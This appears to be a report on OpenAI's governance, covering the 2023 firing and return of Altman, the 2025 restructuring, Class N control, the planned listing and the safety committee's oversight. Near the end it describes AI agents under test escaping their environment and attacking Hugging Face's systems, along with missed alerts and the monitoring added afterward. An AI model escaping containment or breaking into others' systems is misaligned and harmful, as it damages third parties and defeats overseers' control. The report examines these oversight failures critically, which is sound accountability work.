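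Toner testified that the board had several reasons for firing Altman. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she cited "the pattern of behavior related to his honesty and candor", his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and complaints about his management from two senior colleagues. She also testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

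McCauley similarly had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and worried that the nonprofit was losing meaningful oversight of the business just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

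Altman rejected all this, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

Musk's lawyers chose much of this testimony to support their own case, and Sutskever's memo was largely second-hand. But Murati, who worked closely with Altman, gave first-hand support for the main complaint about his candour. She testified about "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Many of the individual episodes in the memo remain unverified.

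### Why the board gave way

No shareholder could vote the directors out, and the law firm WilmerHale later concluded that they had been entitled to fire Altman. But OpenAI's value depended heavily on employees who could quit and on computers Microsoft owned.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to resign stronger than such threats usually are. Someone who quits alone gives up a salary and perhaps some shares, while the company carries on. The offer removed most of that risk, because the staff could move together and keep doing the same kind of research under the same boss. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who joined his company.

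Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed", a remark that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes. But Microsoft had influence even without cutting OpenAI off. Nadella said he would back Altman at either company, and that Microsoft would benefit either way. If the staff had moved, Microsoft would have had the researchers as well as the computers and its existing licence to OpenAI's technology, with no nonprofit board in charge.

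Even a director who cared only about safety might therefore have preferred to give in. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed the staff letter for much the same reason. According to Sarkari Forms, she testified that she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less devoted to AI safety.

The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. After the firing, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in doubt. The sale was back on after Altman returned, and The Information reported that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. Split equally among the employees, $1 billion would have come to about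 $1.3 million each. Most had had few earlier chances to sell their shares.

The board could have held out only if it was willing to let the company fall apart. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The staff quoted the remark in their letter as evidence that the board was unfit.

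Toner's answer was a defensible reading of the Charter. OpenAI had said that its main duty was to humanity, and a board with that duty might have to shut down a lab that had become dangerous. People who threaten to wreck a company can always outbargain a board that will never risk it. But few people would destroy a company over its chief executive's candour. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that his answer at that moment was "definitely 'No'". He said he signed the letter to try to save OpenAI.

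### Employees as "superstakeholders"

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the board's defeat to "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who are indispensable to a company and hold a large claim on its future profits. In the paper's account, superstakeholders rather than shareholders pulled OpenAI away from its mission.

Employees on ordinary salaries tend to want a stable company, because they gain little if a gamble succeeds and may lose their jobs if it fails. But a start-up can rarely afford to pay scarce researchers entirely in cash, so it gives them shares. These researchers can become very rich if a gamble succeeds, and in the AI industry they can easily find another job if it fails, so their appetite for risk comes to resemble a venture capitalist's. They can also do serious damage by leaving, whereas a venture capitalist has usually already handed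 over the money. Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits put it in a similar position.

The chapter describes its account of the firing as speculative. Its claim about power is well supported, because the staff and Microsoft did force the board to back down. Its claim about motives is harder to establish. The firing threatened employees' jobs as well as their shares, so people who wanted only a stable employer had just as much reason to sign. Loyalty to Altman, anger at the board and pressure from colleagues would also have been reasons to sign. Because 97% of the workforce signed, it is impossible to tell whether employees with more shares were more likely to sign.

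Two individual cases also fit the theory badly. Campbell gave safety as her reason for signing. Sutskever, whose vested shares were worth about $4 billion, voted for the firing that put their value at risk, and testified that he was not worried about losing them. These cases show that owning shares did not determine how everyone acted, but they do not refute the theory, which is about what most employees will do. Witnesses also have reasons to describe their own motives favorably.

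The chapter considers two remedies. A lab could pay employees partly in shares whose number depends on meeting safety targets, but whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. These awards also typically run for about three years, while some of the worst risks might take much longer to appear. Alternatively, a lab could pay more in cash, funded by debt that converts to shares if the founders abandon the mission, or that is forgiven if the lab meets its social goals. Finding enough lenders willing to accept those terms is difficult, and would probably have been a serious obstacle for a company that expected to need billions of dollars.

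### How real the board's control was

Some people conclude from these events that the nonprofit never really controlled OpenAI. Altman came close to agreeing on a podcast, where he said that the board had the legal right to fire him but that this "didn't quite work" in practice, and called that a governance failure, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. In court he added that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

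The choice of those successors supports the sceptics. While the new board was taking shape, Altman and Microsoft's leaders discussed candidates by text message. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, responded to the suggestion of Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*. So Altman and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, both had a say in who would supervise him, though neither had a vote. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved two teams that worked on long-term AI risks, including hers.

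OpenAI's directors removed Altman in a day, without the consent of Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion. The nonprofit kept its legal powers afterwards, so the new board could have fired him too. But the old directors lacked the means to run OpenAI against the wishes of its staff and Microsoft.

Others think the structure was sound and the directors used it badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had thought employees would not "feel strongly either way", a serious misjudgement given that they were about to sell shares. WilmerHale's criticisms support this view. The board told staff very little about why it had acted, which gave Altman and Brockman a chance to influence them. McCauley testified that directors heard the two were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup".

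A better-prepared board might have kept Altman from returning. It could have questioned the people named in Sutskever's memo, hired a law firm before the vote, agreed terms with a successor who would stay, given the staff two or three documented examples, and waited until the share sale had closed. But a longer inquiry would have been harder to keep from Altman, and good examples would not have changed Microsoft's offer or its control of the servers. The board's legal power was not enough by itself, so it also had to persuade people. The structure therefore left the board very little room for error, and the board's mistakes are not evidence that the structure was sound.

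The dispute may not have been about safety. WilmerHale found that it wasn't, and the board in its announcement and Toner in her testimony both gave Altman's honesty as the main concern. There is less evidence that safety was the cause. Fortune (2023) reported that anonymous sources had told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public.

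Some of the alleged dishonesty did concern safety. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, which OpenAI was then preparing. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Sutskever's memo included a similar accusation about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted under oath that he did not know whether it had gone through a safety review.

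Part-time directors learn about a lab's products mainly from its managers, and they cannot stop a launch they haven't been told about. If the directors were right that Altman was not consistently candid with them, they had a safety reason to remove him even if no particular product was dangerous. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, but that has little bearing on his point.

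Because the dispute was mainly about trust, it did not show what would happen if the board stopped a dangerous product. The directors asked the staff to accept the loss of a popular leader, for reasons they would not explain, a few weeks before a large payout. If they had kept Altman and delayed one model, with test results to justify the delay, Campbell and other safety staff might well have supported them.

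## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its foundation's endowment

In December 2024, thirteen months after the nonprofit's board had to take Altman back, OpenAI proposed to end the board's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science.

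Not For Private Gain, a coalition whose leaders include a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025 to object to OpenAI's restructuring plan. Its later *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says that the plan would have left the nonprofit with no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. It adds that the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business, because they supervise charities. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", but the plan did not mention that promise.

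OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California, so either state could have gone to court over the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of charities, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan got out, and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it.

In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and from Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but still intended to remove the caps on investors' profits. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) answered a petition that objectors had sent to Bonta, writing that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

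Press reports in January put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion. By September, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) put it at more than $100 billion. OpenAI's rising value explains part of the difference, but the nonprofit's share of the company also grew. Not For Private Gain estimates that $30 billion would have been 9% to 19% of the company, whereas the nonprofit ended up with 26%.

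The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings agreed not to oppose the deal if OpenAI met certain conditions, which the coalition Not For Private Gain counted as 20 concessions. The coalition called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

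Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling reporters that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). His claim overlooks the nonprofit board's firing of Altman, although Altman's reinstatement lends some support to Weissman's case.

### The attorneys general's conditions

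OpenAI's commitments appear in a memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General's Office (2025) and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two largely overlap. These are the conditions that bear most on safety:

- The Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can demand changes or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract must give it "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security.
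- When OpenAI Group's directors deal with safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests or anything else.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, whose meetings he can observe. Within a year, a second Foundation director must also serve on the Foundation's board alone.
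- The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares, or a headquarters outside the state. Delaware must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes.

The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which lets directors defend almost any balance between profit and other interests. OpenAI Group's directors may not balance those interests at all when deciding on safety, so a director who let expected revenue outweigh a known danger would violate the company's charter.

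However, the rule applies only to safety and security issues, which the charter does not define. The memorandum makes clear that these include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides. But if managers treat a launch date or a cut in the safety budget as ordinary business, and the committee doesn't take it up, directors could go back to weighing it against profit. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can also conflict with its mission.

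The extent of the committee's power is also unclear. The memorandum cites a board resolution of 15 September 2024 as the source of that power, but OpenAI had not published the resolution when the coalition wrote. The coalition also doubted that part-time directors could supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own.

Board overlap is the weakest part of the settlement. At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation can dismiss Group directors, but if the Group board made a reckless decision, its own members would largely decide whether to remove themselves. Even with a second director who served only on the Foundation's board, six of the eight could still serve on both. According to Not For Private Gain, the power to appoint and dismiss would be "effectively meaningless" if those directors were loyal mainly to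 the company.

OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". This is partly persuasive, because directors who sit on the company's board should hear about its products earlier than the outsiders who learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. But they will also have spent much of their time helping the company grow. The memorandum requires annual training on the difference between their two sets of duties, which OpenAI Group's compliance chief helps provide.

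Several smaller conditions should help outsiders. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which Delaware law would not require. It must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

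The California memorandum is a contract that only the state and OpenAI can enforce, in a San Francisco court, and it ends only if both agree. That makes it more binding than OpenAI's earlier promises, such as the AGI clause, which OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite in private. The 21 days' notice gives Bonta's office time to study a change, at the Foundation's expense, and to sue if it thinks the directors are breaching their charitable duties, but it doesn't give him a veto.

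### The word "safely"

The wording of the mission matters if directors must decide safety questions by the mission alone. In earlier tax filings, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". In its 2024 filing, it dropped "safely" and described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The OpenAI Foundation uses the shorter wording on its website.

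"Benefits" alone leaves more room for trade-offs than "safely benefits". A director could claim that a model likely to speed up the search for cancer drugs benefits humanity overall, even if it carries a small risk of disaster. It would be harder to claim that the same model does so safely. One can argue that "safely" was redundant, since an AI that causes a catastrophe does not benefit humanity, but that argument does not rule out accepting a small risk for a large benefit.

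The change probably has little legal effect. The memorandum ties OpenAI to the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, not to the summary on a tax form, and Delaware's statement describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. OpenAI had also used nearly the same short wording in its 2018 Charter, which dealt with safety in the principles that followed. In the 2024 filing, OpenAI still wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity" when describing the work of the Safety and Security Committee.

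The deletion is better evidence of how OpenAI likes to present itself than of what its directors must do. The Charter is more useful for understanding the directors' duties. Both states insisted on it, and Delaware required it to serve as the principles by which OpenAI Group carries out its mission. The Charter includes the promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI. However, *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI would have to write this promise into OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation to make it legally binding, and it has not done so.

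### How Class N stock separates control from ownership

The Foundation holds two kinds of stock in OpenAI Group. Its common stock, which was 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, rises and falls with the company's value. Its Class N stock has no monetary value but gives it the power to appoint directors. In most companies, people who sell their shares also give up their votes, but the Foundation's power to appoint directors is separate from its common stock.

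Bracy (2026) emphasised in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board. While the Foundation holds the Class N stock, OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or issue more Class N shares. It needs approval to create other shares that can vote for directors too, with an exception for some Class B stock. Someone who bought all the shares in OpenAI Group except the Class N stock could not install a board of their choice. The Foundation's board could give up the Class N stock, but it would have to reconcile that with its duty to the mission.

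Shareholders' one way to resist is to remove directors. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation lets them do this by a two-thirds vote, but only for up to a third of the board in any twelve months, or two directors on a board of seven. The Foundation would then appoint the replacements, so shareholders could remove a director for blocking a profitable product but could not choose a successor who would approve it.

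A two-thirds vote is hard to reach while the Foundation keeps its shares. At closing, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI Group, and employees and other investors owned 47%. If the Foundation voted to keep a director, removing that director would require the votes of about 90% of the remaining shares, which would be impossible without Microsoft.

If the Foundation sold its ordinary shares, it would become easier to remove OpenAI's directors. The Foundation would keep its Class N stock but lose 26% of the votes on removal, which would pass to buyers who probably care more about returns. The ordinary shares therefore help protect the control that the Class N stock gives it.

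Class N stock can also protect managers. It could block a reckless bidder or keep a complacent board in place. In February 2025, when Musk was trying to buy OpenAI, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain notes that if the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

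### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It had not chosen a date and said that "it may be a while", because some of what it wanted to do would be easier as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Investors valued it at $852 billion at the time.

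Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September, Altman confirmed that the listing had moved to 2027 and called the present an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In the most recent statement, on 4 November 2026, Brockman said he expected OpenAI to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

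People who buy the shares will not be able to elect the company's board, and they will need a charity's consent to sell the company to a higher bidder. When directors consider safety, they must ignore a decision's effect on the share price. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, asked the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses these risks. Bracy, a coalition member, warned that these risks could hurt shareholders "at any moment".

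The coalition argued that investors needed protection, but the public might learn as much as investors would. To sell shares, OpenAI would probably have to describe the Class N rights, the committee's contract and the Foundation's financial terms in a public document that its lawyers had checked line by line. That document would be better evidence than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements in it.

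A listing would also change who can put pressure on the directors. New shares would shrink the Foundation's percentage, including its share of the vote on removing directors, but a two-thirds majority is hard to assemble from thousands of scattered shareholders. The daily share price may matter more than either, because employees would see within hours what a delayed model had cost them, whereas in 2023 they had only one upcoming share sale to worry about.

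### What the nonprofit exchanged

In the restructuring, the nonprofit exchanged its residual claim on OpenAI's business for a 26% stake and a warrant to receive more shares later. Whether that was a good trade depends mostly on how valuable OpenAI becomes.

Suppose the old OpenAI owed its capped investors and employees a total of *C*, and the company turns out to be worth *V*. The old claim would pay the nonprofit *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is less than *C*. The new stake pays 0.26*V*. The two are equal when

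*V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, which gives *V* = *C*/0.74, or about 1.35*C*.

Above that value the old claim pays more. If *C* is $300 billion, the break-even point is about $405 billion.

| Company's value | Old residual claim | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

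This simplified illustration treats the company's value as money that OpenAI pays out all at once, and it leaves out the roughly 2% that the nonprofit would reportedly have received before investors reached their caps. It also undervalues the old claim in the first row, because a claim that would pay nothing today is still worth something if the company might grow.

OpenAI's actual profit caps remain mostly secret. Musk's lawyers put the total cap for outside investors at $261 billion, which would make the break-even valuation about $353 billion. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when the deal closed. On these figures, the nonprofit exchanged a claim worth $239 billion for shares worth $130 billion.

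That probably overstates the loss. The old caps were due to rise, and if all of them had grown by 20% a year, $261 billion would have become about $650 billion after five years. The break-even point would then have been about $880 billion. Any new investors would have added claims, and the nonprofit would have been paid last.

OpenAI also argues that the new structure lets it raise more money, which should make the whole company more valuable. The deal did lift a fundraising restriction that dated from Microsoft's 2019 investment, according to Fortune. But in the illustration, the old claim on a $1 trillion company pays $700 billion, and a 26% stake would match that only if the company were worth about $2.7 trillion.

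The warrant narrows the gap by an uncertain amount. The Foundation will receive extra shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, with more shares the further the price exceeds that threshold. OpenAI has not published the formula. If the company issues no new shares, a tenfold rise from the price at closing would make it worth about $5 trillion, and the Foundation's stake would be worth $3.4 trillion less than its old claim. The warrant could not add nearly enough to close the gap at that valuation, because it would only be starting to grant shares.

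At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report on a tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If those rights are the warrant, it adds about a fifth to the value of the stake.

The Foundation's board approved the terms unanimously after taking advice from independent financial advisers, and Bonta's agreement not to object assumed that the terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Outsiders cannot check whether they were, because neither the advisers' calculations nor the old caps are public. Not For Private Gain considers it unlikely that the stake and warrant together match the expected value of the old claim.

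The restructuring leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI disappoints or does only moderately well, and much worse off if OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies in history. OpenAI had designed the profit cap for that second case, in which most of the money would now go to shareholders. The size of these gains and losses is less clear than their direction.

### The endowment and the grants so far

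The nonprofit had about $14 million at the start of 2025. When the restructuring closed, its stake was worth about $130 billion, and by the end of the year its stake and share rights were together worth $167 billion. That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

The Foundation is almost certainly richer now. ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026) dates the $852 billion valuation to March 2026. At that valuation, a 26% stake is worth about $220 billion, not counting the warrant, or less if new investors have diluted it. Nearly all of this wealth is in OpenAI shares, which have no public market yet, so the Foundation could not turn much of it into cash quickly.

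When the restructuring closed, Taylor (2025) pledged in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would spend $25 billion on health and curing diseases and on "AI resilience". The latter means technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks, much as the cybersecurity industry protects banks and power grids. Taylor gave no deadline for the spending.

The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In the eight months to early December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The grants include $50 million for 163 US nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says these nonprofits are free to use any company's AI or none.

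One billion dollars is only 4% of the pledge and 0.6% of the assets in the tax filing, though it is a lot for a charity that had hardly any staff a year earlier. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. It is not legally a private foundation, so it can spend more slowly.

### An overseer with a stake in growth

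Suppose the Safety and Security Committee halts an important model and OpenAI's value falls by 10%. If the Foundation still owns 26% of an $852 billion company, it loses about $22 billion, almost as much as its entire pledge. Its directors cannot keep the endowment for themselves, but their own committee's decision would reduce the money available for medical research.

The safety rule ought to stop directors from considering the value of the Foundation's stake, because it bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests and the Foundation is a shareholder. But Taylor wrote that the mission would be advanced "through both the business and the Foundation", and that the Foundation's stake will be worth more the more the company succeeds. A director could sincerely conclude that a risky launch serves the mission because the profits will pay for cures. The memorandum does not explicitly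 rule out that argument, which is more tempting than an appeal to shareholders' profits because it sounds charitable.

The nonprofit would also have gained from growth under the old terms. Once investors had reached their caps, it would have received nearly all of each extra dollar, compared with 26 cents now. But that money was a distant prospect, and the directors who fired Altman had no large endowment to protect. Their successors have a public pledge to keep and grantees who depend on the share price.

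Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant makes this worse by rewarding speed when the public might need caution. The argument is only partly convincing. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 17% a year, and the warrant depends on the share price at the end of that period, so a six-month delay in 2027 need not affect it much. But the warrant does reward taking large risks, because it pays only if the share price rises that much and is worth nothing whether OpenAI falls just short or collapses.

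The Foundation's giving can also conflict with its holdings. Some of the most useful work on AI resilience would look for dangerous flaws in OpenAI's models, and publishing them could hurt sales. Not For Private Gain predicts that the Foundation will be tempted to avoid such research and to favour projects that teach people to use ChatGPT.

The Foundation could reduce these conflicts by gradually selling its shares after a listing and investing in something else, though neither state required it to sell. It would still appoint OpenAI Group's board through its Class N stock, and it would lose much less money by halting a model. But it would have fewer votes to protect a cautious director from removal, and it would miss out on the growth that was supposed to compensate it for giving up the residual claim.

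## OpenAI's safety oversight since the restructuring

OpenAI's settlement with California and Delaware has been in force since October 2025. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that had opposed the restructuring, reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. From public information, its lawyers could confirm that OpenAI was keeping five. They presumed it was keeping another eight, because nothing suggested otherwise, and judged three potentially broken.

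Most of the five are easy to see from outside, such as keeping the headquarters in California and the Charter on the website. The rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions was among the three potentially broken.

### The two boards

The Foundation's board has grown from eight members to eleven since the restructuring closed. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. In September, it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to the Foundation's board alone. Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, are the only Foundation directors who don't also sit on the company's board. Christiano attends the company board's meetings as a non-voting observer, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

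The states had required a second separate director within a year, and OpenAI met the deadline about six weeks early. The appointment barely changed the balance of votes, because the share of Foundation directors who sit on both boards fell only from seven in eight to nine in eleven. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, dismissing a member of OpenAI Group's board takes six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade four people who sit on that board themselves.

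The two directors can still be useful without a majority. They can ask awkward questions, and either could resign in public. Either could also sue the other directors for neglecting the mission, which hardly anyone else is allowed to do. But Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

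The Foundation also has very few staff. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and by September it still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any Foundation employee worked on overseeing OpenAI Group. The known hires were for grants and general operations.

At the May trial of Musk's lawsuit, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so the remark may mean less than it seems to. Still, the description is odd, because the nonprofit's main remaining power over the business is to overrule it on safety.

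### What the committee has done about releases

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, as chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, but the Safety and Security Committee can halt the release.

Kolter testified in May that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". It had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information before its final review, he said. He said nobody had pushed back. The committee is not known to have stopped a release altogether.

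This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does its job. Kolter gave it under oath, and a delay costs OpenAI sales. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models were late, by how long or why. The testimony would fit a two-day delay to finish paperwork as well as a two-month delay to fix a dangerous flaw. The delays might also have come before the restructuring, because the committee has existed since 2024. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

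The committee enforces the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025, although it had promised to review it every year. The framework does not mention the committee's power to stop a release. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, saying that a statement in the model's safety report was there to clarify ambiguous wording in the framework, according to Nolan (2026).

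In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and EU law. California can fine the company for breaking this framework. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the first policy, the Preparedness Framework, partly because it applies mostly to models released to the public, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used only internally. In July 2026 an internal model caused the most serious safety failure in OpenAI's history.

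### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table shows who knew about the problem and when. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June alert, which is from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

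| Date in 2026 | Who knew, and what they did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed agents breaking their restrictions |
| 27 June | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and soon restarted the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's staff investigated another alert and traced the attack to their own agents |
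| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its role |

The leaders who dealt with the incident in early July had not heard what the team saw in May, so they repaired the system without understanding how serious the problem was. OpenAI accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

The Safety and Security Committee first appears in the public record on 21 July, after the attack, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new restrictions. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was reviewing the incident "with oversight from" the committee. OpenAI also promised to bring the committee the finished review. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the warnings in May and June, or about earlier failures to contain models.

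If nobody told the committee, it could not use its power to stop OpenAI during the six weeks when stopping would have helped. The restructuring gave the committee stronger powers, but it still depends on the company's staff to tell it when to use them, as the directors who fired Altman did. If somebody did tell the committee and it let the tests continue, the public should know why.

The incident also exposed a limit in the rule that safety decisions must serve only the mission. The rule binds directors, but on 27 June on-call staff decided that the test could continue, and they probably did not consider OpenAI's charter.

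Halting a release would not have helped either, because the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee's authority also covers model development, but a few part-time directors cannot follow every test. They would need their own staff, or a rule that certain alerts go directly to them.

Not For Private Gain argues that the incident casts doubt on whether OpenAI is following the mission-only rule. That may be so, but the public evidence points more clearly to bad communication than to greed. Nobody has produced a document in which a director weighed revenue against the danger. Anthropic and Meta, which have different structures, also found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case the most serious.

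### What OpenAI disclosed and changed

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risks, published their own investigation of how the models had behaved. California law had not required OpenAI to report the incident, even to the state. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law exempts the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing so much, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

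OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and safety work, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the run on 28 August, 40 days after the alert that led it to discover the attack.

OpenAI ran the tests behind the attack without the automated monitoring it used elsewhere. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for tests in which its most capable models use software tools. It is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, the on-call staff might well have stopped the test in June.

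The pause is better evidence of good intentions than anything OpenAI has written about safety, because it delayed valuable research. But OpenAI was also under heavy pressure to act. By early August, the attorneys general of 15 states were demanding answers from the company (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI describes the pause as the company's decision. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking what action, if any, the committee had taken. If the committee ordered the pause or had to approve the restart, OpenAI could greatly strengthen the case for its structure by saying so.

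### California's investigation

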